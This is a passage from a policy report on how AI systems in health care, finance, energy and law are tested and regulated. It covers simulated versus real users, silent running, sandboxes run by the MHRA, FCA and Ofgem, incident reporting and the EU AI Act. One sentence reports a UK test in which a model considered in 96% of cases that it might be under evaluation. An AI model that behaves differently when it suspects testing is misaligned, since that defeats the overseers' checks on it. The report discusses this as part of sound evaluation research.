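| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with the chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation gave some warning about naming conditions, since it reproduced more than half of the drop, but it gave no warning about the course of action.

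The simulated patients also poorly predicted where real people would have trouble. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about two or three points better. For naming conditions, the two sets of results had no relationship.

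*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in customer service. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. For the comparison, 451 people replaced the simulated customers across 165 tasks, while the agent stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

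The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their full name, email and order number at once, and they rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. About 49% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of the messages from people.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators on how closely they resembled people. The best reached 76 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small experiment, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

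The benchmark's automatic marking was a separate problem. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes, and of those it marked as successes, people judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. People's judgement is not a perfect standard either, because a customer may well call a refund a success even when the shop's policy forbids it.

Simulated users can also hide a context failure. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They were the worst stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The success rate of the agent being tested changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

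Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, as long as people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. Mondal and Bhardwaj would also require developers to calibrate a simulator against data from real deployments, and would never let it certify a system on its own. That is sensible, but calibration requires collecting the data that simulators were meant to replace.

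### Trials with real users

Testing with members of the public can be cheap. The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The time of the researchers and the seven doctors who prepared the scenarios added to the cost, but a company that plans to offer medical advice to millions of people could easily afford a trial like this.

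Test participants have to resemble the eventual users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Medical students probably know better than the public which facts to give the model and which of its suggestions to take seriously. A developer who tested a chatbot on medical students could therefore be badly misled about how well it would work for the public.

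Trials with doctors or lawyers cost more, because their time is expensive and there are fewer of them. Participants also usually act out scenarios, as they did in the Oxford trial, and they don't work in the deployer's own software.

### Silent running

In silent running, the system receives live data but nobody acts on its output. MetroHealth ran the Epic sepsis model this way for nine months and learned how many alerts to expect and how early they would come.

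A hospital can start more cheaply by testing a model on stored records. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had performed well where it was developed. On 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, its AUC was only 0.60. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. The Michigan researchers found the weakness in Epic's model using their hospital's own records, so a hospital could in principle have found it before turning on the alerts.

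*RISED* is a set of statistical checks for such records. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried them on a model that used 99,492 records of American hospital patients with diabetes. Recording the same facts in a different format hardly changed the model's predictions. But its AUC differed by 0.262 between groups of patients, and moving the decision threshold changed the result for up to 49.1% of patients. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. The checks are free to run, but a hospital needs its own data to find out whether these problems matter there.

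Rare errors take longer to find. If an error occurs with probability *p* each time and the occasions are independent, the number of trials *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The Kwinana battery's offers broke the rules in about one five-minute interval in 840. If the errors had been evenly spread, testing for roughly 2,500 intervals, or nine days, would have been enough to find one. They probably came in clusters, so a quiet fortnight might have contained none. If a demand forecast fails only in a once-a-decade freeze, running it for one winter without acting on its output would most likely miss the failure. Replaying old weather data would be a better test.

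Silent running also cannot show how people would react to the system's outputs, such as whether nurses would ignore an alert or how other traders would respond to a battery's offers.

### Supervised use

The last step is to let people use the system while someone watches closely. Unell and colleagues studied a language model inside the record system of an American academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%).

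The researchers tried to predict, before the model had answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Their best predictor used the text of the question, the user's job and department, and which of two language models would reply. Over 4.5 months of new questions, it had an AUC of 0.719, which was 16.3% higher than that of a predictor that used only the text. A version without the text did only slightly worse than the best one, so knowing who was asking was at least as useful as knowing the question.

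In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. These rejection rates do not measure how often the answers were wrong, because the nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary or may have overlooked similar mistakes.

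So far, the predictor offers little protection. At its most cautious setting, it caught 167 of 168 rejections, but only by flagging 415 of the 427 questions. At its strictest, it flagged 25 questions and was right about 22 of them, but missed the other 146 rejections. The 39% rejection rate among these questions can't be generalized to all answers, because some staff rated far more often than others. Doctors in training used the system a lot but seldom rated it.

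Still, only the deployer can get this kind of evidence. An outside tester would not have known that cardiologists and nurse practitioners in one hospital wanted different things from the same tool.

### Why good scores mislead

Mondal and Bhardwaj find three recurring faults in the evaluations behind their 28 cases, which come from education, health care, software engineering and law:

- *Proxy displacement* means that testers measure something convenient in place of what matters. One health care program used patients' costs to represent their need for care, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.
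- *Temporal collapse* means that testers measure performance once, while people are using the AI, and overlook later effects. A student may finish an exercise faster with a chatbot and learn less from it.
- *Distributional concealment* means that a good average hides poor results for some group or place. The paper's examples include a tenant-screening score that hid racial disparities.

None of the 28 cases comes from finance or energy, but the faults are not limited to the four fields. If the Massachusetts allegations are true, Earnest's scorecard is an example of distributional concealment.

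Harder benchmarks would help find some of these failures, as Mondal and Bhardwaj accept, but making a benchmark harder does not make a patient's costs a valid measure of need. They want testers to measure how a person's abilities change with the AI, separately for each group and over time. Their example, which uses invented numbers, is a coding assistant that helps senior engineers but makes junior ones worse at their jobs. A standard benchmark would have supported buying it for everyone. They propose this method but do not try it in a new deployment.

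Raman and colleagues make the more modest proposal that benchmark designers publish a *BenchmarkCard*, a short form listing the benchmark's assumptions. The designer records who wrote the examples, whether each one contains all the necessary facts, whether the model receives one message or a whole conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital then marks which of these assumptions hold for its planned use. Most of the assumptions behind the Oxford team's direct test of the models would not hold for a patient chatbot.

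The card is the starting point for what Raman and colleagues call *staged evaluation*:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real questions and conversations.
3. Measure how much worse the system does on them, and improve it until the drop is acceptable.
4. Decide which assumptions about people's decisions matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

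Better benchmarks can help only with the first three steps. By Raman and colleagues' count, they could close only about half of the gap in the Oxford example (31 of 61 points). The rest arose when people made the final decision, and a set of prompts and answers cannot record what someone does after closing the chat. A better benchmark would also make only the score more accurate, and patients would be no better off unless someone then improved the system.

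Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve deployments. They reply to the objection that the whole process costs too much by saying that the early steps need only a few samples from the deployment. That's fair for conversations, but a randomised trial is still expensive, and a small clinic is unlikely to run one.

### Testing finished applications

Two government-backed programmes have tried to test applications as well as the models inside them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, runs Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. *Model testing* checks claimed abilities with scripted prompts, *red teaming* has people try to break the application's rules, and *field testing* has people use the application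 normally.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal and plan a trip. NIST chose these tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. Keeping a plot secret, for example, resembles protecting private information.

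NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but each application's results also varied by level of testing. The television guide had its worst result in ordinary use, while the meal planner had its worst on the scripted prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Each level used different prompts and partly different questions, so the gaps between levels are only a rough guide. Even so, a tester who had run only the scripts would have missed the television guide's worst result.

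ARIA shows that a central body can study people using finished applications. It does not certify those applications, and its trip-planning task is very different from signing a patient's notes. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later rounds are meant to let agencies and industries set their own risk tolerance.

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes applications from ten industries, including banking and health care. Each had to be live or about to go live, and the testers had to examine the whole application.

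The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content. No one had the right test data ready, so people and AI had to create it for each application. Testers also found it useful to check intermediate steps, such as which document a search tool had retrieved. This should help find integration failures, because testers may not be able to tell from the final answer alone which part went wrong.

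The pilot needed human experts at every stage, which makes such testing hard to scale. It took "hundreds of hours", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The pilot continues as a sandbox, described in OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It shows that outsiders can test real applications if the deployer gives them access, but it was not designed to measure how many later failures such testing prevents.

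### Would better models and central tests be enough?

Better models could make much of this work unnecessary. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out that the Oxford trial used models that are now old, and included no reasoning models or special instructions. Google's symptom checker was more accurate when it was instructed to ask questions, and some current models guess far less often than others when they lack a fact. If a developer trains a model to ask where the pain is, or to report that it cannot find a suitable court case, every deployer benefits without running a trial.

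Central evaluators could also test far more of the work that sectors do. They could hire lawyers to write research questions and look up every case a model cites. They could recruit patients who speak different dialects. One good test of this kind would spare thousands of clinics and law firms from each running a worse one.

The argument for better testing before release is strong for failures that begin in the model or in an ordinary conversation with it. The argument is still unproven for users, since Bean and colleagues caution that higher benchmark scores may not carry over to them. Models may also recognise when a central test is taking place. In a UK test reported in December 2026, one model considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation.

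The argument for better testing before release is much weaker for failures that depend on local facts. Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis software, and no test at a national laboratory could have found both without the two hospitals' data. Knight Capital's failure depended on which code a technician had copied to which server that week, so the program would still have failed in August even if a central evaluator had approved it in June.

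Incentives are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A clinician who checks every draft carefully in a study may only have time to skim them at work. The companies that review Medicare requests earn a share of the savings, which could lead them to set up their software to refuse more requests. A tester whose pay doesn't depend on what the software recommends has no such incentive.

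## How do sector regulators test and monitor AI?

Sector regulators have legal power over the organisations that use AI or the companies that supply it, so they can demand records that a central evaluator would not see. Depending on the field, they can also fine a firm, order a product off the market or take away a licence. They seldom test AI systems themselves.

Suppose a bank has bought a fraud detector. Its regulator could test the detector on the regulator's own collection of scams, read the bank's report on its own tests, or publish advice on how banks should test such software. Only the regulator's own test could show that the detector misses a scam the bank never thought of. Reading the bank's report can still reveal a small sample or a badly chosen measure, while advice helps only if the bank follows it.

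### Medical devices in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software with a medical purpose. A manufacturer first writes down the product's *intended purpose*, such as helping dermatologists find skin cancer in adults. This statement largely determines whether the product counts as a medical device and which risk class it is in. For most products in the lowest class, Class I, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. For higher classes, an independent organisation called an approved body reviews the manufacturer's evidence. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report serious incidents. The MHRA can demand information, suspend sales or order a recall.

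Much AI goes through the lightest version of this process or avoids it altogether. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers have declared many AI products to be Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks. It also quotes recent MHRA guidance that an AI scribe is not a medical device under the current rules if it only transcribes, summarises conversations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The product that dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result may therefore never have needed approval. The exemption relies on the clinician's review, which is a weak safeguard when errors are rare and clinicians have little time.

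In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by two practising doctors. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). They chose to take part, so they may be more worried than most people in the field.

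The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones, and HTN adds some detail:

- **Staged authorisation.** Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would widen its permission as evidence accumulated. The commission compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.
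- **Continuous monitoring.** Manufacturers would track a device throughout its working life and have a clear way to report declining performance or emerging risks, as well as incidents.
- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up a particular device and see its safety record, including adverse incidents.
- **Stronger powers.** The MHRA could impose financial penalties on manufacturers that break the rules.
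- **Shared responsibility.** Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden.

The UK government accepted all 44 of the AI commission's recommendations in October, but most of the work is still to come. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on changes to AI devices, and to consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

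How much staged authorisation reveals depends on how many times people use the system in the first stage and how carefully they check it. As with silent running, about 3/*p* uses give a 95% chance of meeting an error that has probability *p*. If staff notice only a share *d* of such errors, they need about 3/(*pd*) uses for the same chance of noticing one. For an error that occurs in one note in 10,000 and that staff notice half the time, they would need 60,000 notes. Ten hospitals that each produce 300 notes a day would reach that number in 20 days, while a single doctor with 40 notes a day would need nearly seven years. A supervised stage in a few small clinics could therefore find no errors and still provide little evidence about rare ones.

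### The AI Airlock

The MHRA also runs a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, in which it works with a few developers on problems that the current rules handle badly. The second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, received 51 applications and accepted seven products, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

One of the seven products in the Airlock was TORTUS, an AI scribe. The MHRA wanted to establish when such a product stops being a documentation tool and starts to influence clinical decisions, for example by suggesting diagnostic codes. Another was a chatbot for people on a weight-loss programme, and the question was which features or claims would make a wellness product a medical device. The Airlock therefore examines how the rules apply to a product as much as whether it works. For at least three of the seven, the work centred on a "simulation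 workshop", a round-table discussion among experts, not a computer simulation.

Several of the MHRA's conclusions match the evidence from hospitals. It concluded that controlled tests do not reproduce real use well enough, so manufacturers should plan their monitoring from the outset. It also concluded that people may check a system less carefully once they get used to its being right, so human oversight can weaken over time, and that products built on language models can begin to do things outside their intended purpose if they have no active safeguards. For example, a summarising tool that starts to recommend treatment may have become a different kind of device without its maker announcing a change.

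The MHRA also warns that a statistically significant change in performance may not matter clinically, and that a clinically important change may not be statistically significant. Suppose a tool leaves out a relevant fact in 1% of its summaries, and a hospital checks 500 summaries before an update and 500 after it. If the update doubles the rate to 2%, staff will find about five omissions before it and about ten after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that checked a million summaries each time could confirm a rise from 1% to 1.05%, which would make little difference at any one hospital. A useful threshold needs to include both the largest acceptable decline in performance and the number of cases to check.

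The third phase, which opened for applications in October, will focus on monitoring devices after deployment, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

### When the software changes

Medical devices used to stay much the same after approval, but an AI product may get new training data, new instructions or a new base model every few months. The manufacturer has to decide whether each update is a "significant change" that requires a fresh assessment.

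Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer specifies in advance which updates it expects to make, how far each may go and how it will test them. It can then make those updates without a full reassessment each time. British law does not yet formally provide for such plans, although the MHRA supports them.

In February 2026 the MHRA asked experts to try out a draft flowchart for deciding what counts as a significant change. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, most thought that it would be significant to extend a product from adults to children or to give patients a tool designed for professionals. They found changes to the display harder to judge, because an edit as small as moving a decimal point could lead to a wrong dose. The experts also thought that a plan for changes should not include any that the manufacturer cannot monitor.

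Small changes can add up too. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.3 points would all qualify, and the product would end up 3 points less accurate than the version the reviewers saw. A limit measured from the original version would prevent this. The workshop participants wanted a way to track cumulative change but could not say when a product effectively becomes a new one.

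If a manufacturer's product sends text to another company's language model, that company can change the model in ways the manufacturer may not know about. The workshop did not resolve how to handle this. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by paying for a fixed version of the model, or by running the same test cases every night and investigating any change in the answers.

### The American approach to devices

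The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also works mainly from manufacturers' evidence. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since the law changed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, an option that British manufacturers are still waiting for.

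After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies heavily on incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report device-related deaths within ten working days. The FDA can order further studies of some higher-risk devices, but no general rule requires the maker of an AI device to measure its accuracy at each hospital that uses it. If such a rule had applied to the Epic sepsis model, it might have exposed the wide variation in the model's performance much earlier.

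The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support tools for health professionals from FDA oversight if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. As with British scribes, the law treats a person's ability to check the output as a reason for less regulation.

### Live testing by British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. It can demand documents, make a firm pay for an independent review, impose fines and withdraw a firm's permission to trade. It has chosen to rely on its existing rules for AI and to offer help with testing.

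The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms ready to put a system into use. A firm applies with a specific product, and FCA staff and a technical partner, Advai, help it plan tests, assess the results and monitor the product in the market. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, according to The Intermediary. The second group began testing in April 2026. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* lists its projects, which include payments by AI agents, money laundering detection and customer identity checks.

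This testing is much closer to real use than a laboratory benchmark because it involves the firm's own data, software and customers. But the firm still does most of it. Firms also volunteer, so the participants are probably more careful than the average bank, and their results will not show how well the rest of the industry tests its AI.

It is too early to judge what the participants have learned. The FCA has said that the scheme is helping them with questions about evaluation, live monitoring, governance and risk management, but not what answers they have found. When it announced the second group, the FCA (2026) confirmed that its evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. It also promised a report on good and poor practice in 2026. In the consultation before the scheme began, some respondents were concerned about data quality, the difficulty of seeing inside models bought from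 other companies, and the complexity of deployment, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. A bank that cannot see how a supplier's model changes has much the same problem as a medical device maker.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial authorities for their wait-and-see approach to AI, and called on the FCA and the Bank of England to run AI stress tests. In an ordinary stress test, the Bank gives every large bank the same imaginary recession and compares how well they would survive it. An AI version could send the same new scam to several banks' fraud detectors, or simulate the same sudden fall in prices for several firms' trading models.

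Live testing examines each firm separately, so it cannot show whether the firms' errors overlap. A stress test could, but it would be harder to run for trading models because each model's trades would change the prices the others respond to. The testers would therefore have to simulate the market as well as the shock.

### American guidance on bank models

American bank regulators publish advice on *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. In April 2026 three of them replaced their 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models, who should be responsible for them, and how to handle models from outside suppliers.

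The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and excludes software that only follows fixed rules. The guidance covers a bank's credit score but not its language-model help desk. Bank of America's money-laundering detection system would probably be covered if its risk scores came from a statistical model, but might not be if they came from written rules alone.

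The guidance is advisory, even for the models it covers. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks using generative AI must still meet general requirements on risk management and governance. Bank regulators can also act against unsafe practices whatever software is involved. But the guidance has no standard for how many test conversations are enough for an AI assistant, or how often to repeat them. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

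### Ofgem's advice and sandboxes

Ofgem can fine energy companies that break the conditions of their licences, and it considers those conditions adequate for AI at present. Its guidance adds good practice. The second edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), covers governance, risk and staff skills, and gives more detail than the first on explaining how AI reaches its results. Small companies can use simpler arrangements than large ones.

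Whether a company can test a system thoroughly depends on the system's connections and settings as well as on whether it learns from data. Ofgem draws too sharp a contrast when it writes that AI systems "cannot be fully tested", whereas other software may be. Knight Capital's program followed fixed rules, yet nobody discovered what it would do until it received live orders on the eighth server.

An energy company that plans to use AI can take its plan to Ofgem's AI Reg Lab. The lab is a guided discussion with a panel of experts about a real or hypothetical use, and nobody runs the software. The July 2026 session covered AI that helps companies decide on large investments. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) lists six lessons from the session, including that people should remain accountable for decisions and that companies should not rely on a recommendation they cannot explain or challenge. These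 are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy. They are sensible, but they do not cover how a company can keep its staff attentive after many good recommendations.

Ofgem decided in June 2026 to add a technical sandbox, where companies will run AI on agreed data, away from live equipment and real customers. The 12-month pilot was due to start in late autumn, after Ofgem had published guidance for participants and set up the pilot's governance. The lessons are due by the end of 2027. According to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), taking part will not amount to approval.

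The 32 respondents to the consultation wanted tests of whole working processes, including data feeds and existing procedures, and Ofgem plans to test some of these connections in simulation. Such a test might catch an error like the one at the Kwinana battery, if that error came from an incorrect cost figure or a mistake in the bidding program. It would not show the cost of re-trading unless the simulation also included the network.

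Respondents also wanted to use *synthetic data*, which a computer generates to resemble real records. Testers can use it to simulate a −40°C week without waiting for one, but the simulation will include only the problems its designers thought of. It might miss, for example, customers switching on old electric heaters that appear in nobody's data. Ofgem has a separate scheme, the Energy Regulation Sandbox, for live trials that need some flexibility in the rules.

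New York has started with a more basic requirement. In September 2026 the state's utility commission ordered utilities to list every use they make of AI. A regulator needs to know which companies use a program to warn them when it fails elsewhere. The list would also be a first step towards counting uses, which is necessary for calculating a failure rate. However, a list does not test anything, and a utility might overlook a model inside a supplier's product.

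### Law firms and courts

Legal regulators license people and firms, and they generally don't examine software. Courts set the most direct requirement by holding whoever files a document responsible for its contents. The English High Court made this clear in the Ayinde judgment. In American federal courts, under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, confirms that they have made reasonable inquiries into the law. Some American judges also require parties to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked the output.

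These rules make it easy to identify who is responsible for a fake case, but they do little to establish how often a research product invents citations. A firm that wants to know whether the rate is one in 50 or one in 5,000 has to run its own tests or trust the vendor.

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority came closer to reviewing a system in 2025, when it licensed Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Before granting the licence, the regulator asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect clients' information and prevent hallucinations. The firm's software does not suggest case law and needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain responsible. Leaving out a risky function, such as suggesting case law, may be a better safeguard than asking someone to check it.

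A company offering a general chatbot normally needs no such licence in England, because anyone may give most kinds of legal advice there. Many people who cite invented cases in court have no lawyer, so legal regulators have no power over them or the chatbot. The only check may be the judge or an opponent who looks up the cases.

### Where an incident report goes

Suppose a British patient receives a letter that names the wrong drug, because an AI scribe confused two similar names. The report could travel as follows:

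1. The patient notices and calls the clinic, which corrects the letter.
2. Someone at the clinic suspects the scribe. The mistake looks the same as a slip by the doctor, so staff may have to compare the letter with the recording.
3. The clinic tells the company that sells the scribe. It can also use the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA.
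4. If the scribe is a medical device and the incident is serious, the manufacturer has to report it to the MHRA. Tighter rules on this took effect in June 2025, and the longest deadline is now 15 days.
5. The manufacturer looks for the cause. If it lies in the base model, the manufacturer can ask the model's developer to fix it.

An error can go unreported at any step. Suppose AI scribes put 1,000 wrong drug names into letters. If patients notice 300 and mention 200 of them, staff trace 100 of those to the software, and one in ten of those leads to a report, the MHRA will receive ten reports. If the scribe is not a medical device, step 4 does not apply.

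Incident reports are also a poor way to detect gradual decline. If a skin cancer tool drops from finding 90% of cancers to 80%, each missed cancer still looks like one of the expected misses, so nobody sees an "incident". The decline becomes visible only when someone adds up the results. This is the best argument for the commission's proposal that manufacturers report degraded performance as well as individual events.

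Other sectors have reporting duties too, but their drafters mostly had other problems in mind.

| Sector | Examples of existing duties | What can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | British and American device manufacturers report serious incidents, and American hospitals report deaths | Errors by software that is not a device, and gradual decline |
| Finance | American banks report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and British firms tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know | Unfair or mistaken decisions by a system that is running normally |
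| Energy | American utilities report major disturbances to the Department of Energy | Bad forecasts or price offers that cause no power cut |
| Legal work | English solicitors report serious breaches of their regulator's rules, including their own | Fake cases that nobody finds, and those filed by people without lawyers |

None of these duties requires anyone to tell the developer of the base model about a failure, so a recurring fault can go unnoticed. If ten companies build scribes on the same model and each hears of one letter with a missing "null", each may dismiss it as a one-off. If the developer received all ten reports, it would recognise the pattern and could correct the fault for every product at once. Whether it receives them depends on contracts and goodwill. To reproduce the failure, the developer would also need to know which version of the model was running and what instructions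 the scribe company had given it.

### Staff and skills

Regulators' sandboxes can handle only a few systems at a time. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the Airlock sandbox has worked with 11 innovators over two phases and accepted 14% of applicants in the second. This limited capacity would not matter much if every manufacturer benefited from what the 11 learned. In an independent evaluation of the second phase, participants praised the programme, and their most consistent request was for clearer guidance that applies to the whole system.

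Limited funding is part of the problem. In March 2025, the government accepted a recommendation to strengthen the MHRA's AI skills and wrote that the agency was expanding its capacity "within existing resources", according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). It accepted a call for long-term funding only "in principle", according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The Department of Health and Social Care has since funded the Airlock for three years from April 2026, but this does not pay for everything the commission wants the MHRA to do.

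Regulators also use outside experts. The FCA uses Advai for technical work, and the MHRA draws on universities, health bodies and two research centres on digital health and AI. This is quicker than recruiting specialists, who earn far more at technology companies. Regulators still need enough staff of their own to notice when an outside expert or a manufacturer has chosen a test that makes a system look better than it is.

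Hospitals will do much of the monitoring, and they may be the bigger constraint. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said "the real test" would be whether the health service had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale required. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in British hospitals, said performance can change once a system is in routine use. He sells the service the commission recommends, but the Epic cases also support measuring performance locally.

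### Has any scheme caught a failure before it did harm?

There seems to be no published case in which the Airlock, AI Live Testing or the AI Reg Lab found a specific fault that would otherwise have reached patients or customers. The closest example is the Airlock's finding that language-model products can drift beyond their intended purpose. This is useful to other manufacturers, but the MHRA presents it as a general lesson rather than a case where an injury was prevented.

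The schemes are new, and most are partly meant to help regulators write better rules. Firms may also fix a fault during testing and prefer not to publicise it. The lack of published successes is therefore weak evidence that the schemes fail.

Comparing participants with other firms would not soon show whether a sandbox prevents serious failures. If 30% of AI products had a serious failure within two years and a sandbox halved that risk, we would expect about one failure among seven participants instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Regulators could learn more by logging every fault found in a sandbox, its cause, and whether the firm's earlier tests had missed it. They could then run the uncorrected product on stored records to estimate how many people the fault would have affected.

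The clearest results so far come from enforcement after harm has occurred. The SEC, Western Australia's energy regulator and the Massachusetts Attorney General all obtained details that no outside tester could have collected, and some of their remedies, such as the yearly fair lending tests required of Earnest, may prevent a repeat. But Massachusetts could impose those tests on only one lender, and only after investigating decisions that went back more than seven years.

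## How should testing be divided between central evaluators and sector regulators?

Central evaluators know how to test models but have few legal powers, while sector regulators have the powers but seldom run tests. The European Union divides the work by law. Britain and the United States rely mostly on agreements with AI companies.

### The division in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). National authorities supervise most *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes software for scoring loan applicants and some AI in medical devices.

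Some companies make both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, puts such products under the AI Office alone. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- AI related to products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
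- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where a specialist authority already supervises them
- AI for the administration of justice

The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the AI in one of those search engines gave a French lawyer an invented precedent, as reportedly happened to the British prosecutor, the Office would be its supervisor.

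Under these rules, two products with the same fault can have different supervisors. Suppose two AI scribes run on the same model, so a fault in the model would appear in both, and neither counts as a medical device. The AI Office supervises the scribe made by the model's developer, and a national authority supervises the one made by a start-up.

The amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, an authority that finds a badly tested credit-scoring system has to rely on other laws.

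### The division in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the sector regulators hold most of the legal powers. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the laboratories and the American government about access. In September, Anthropic had reportedly declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

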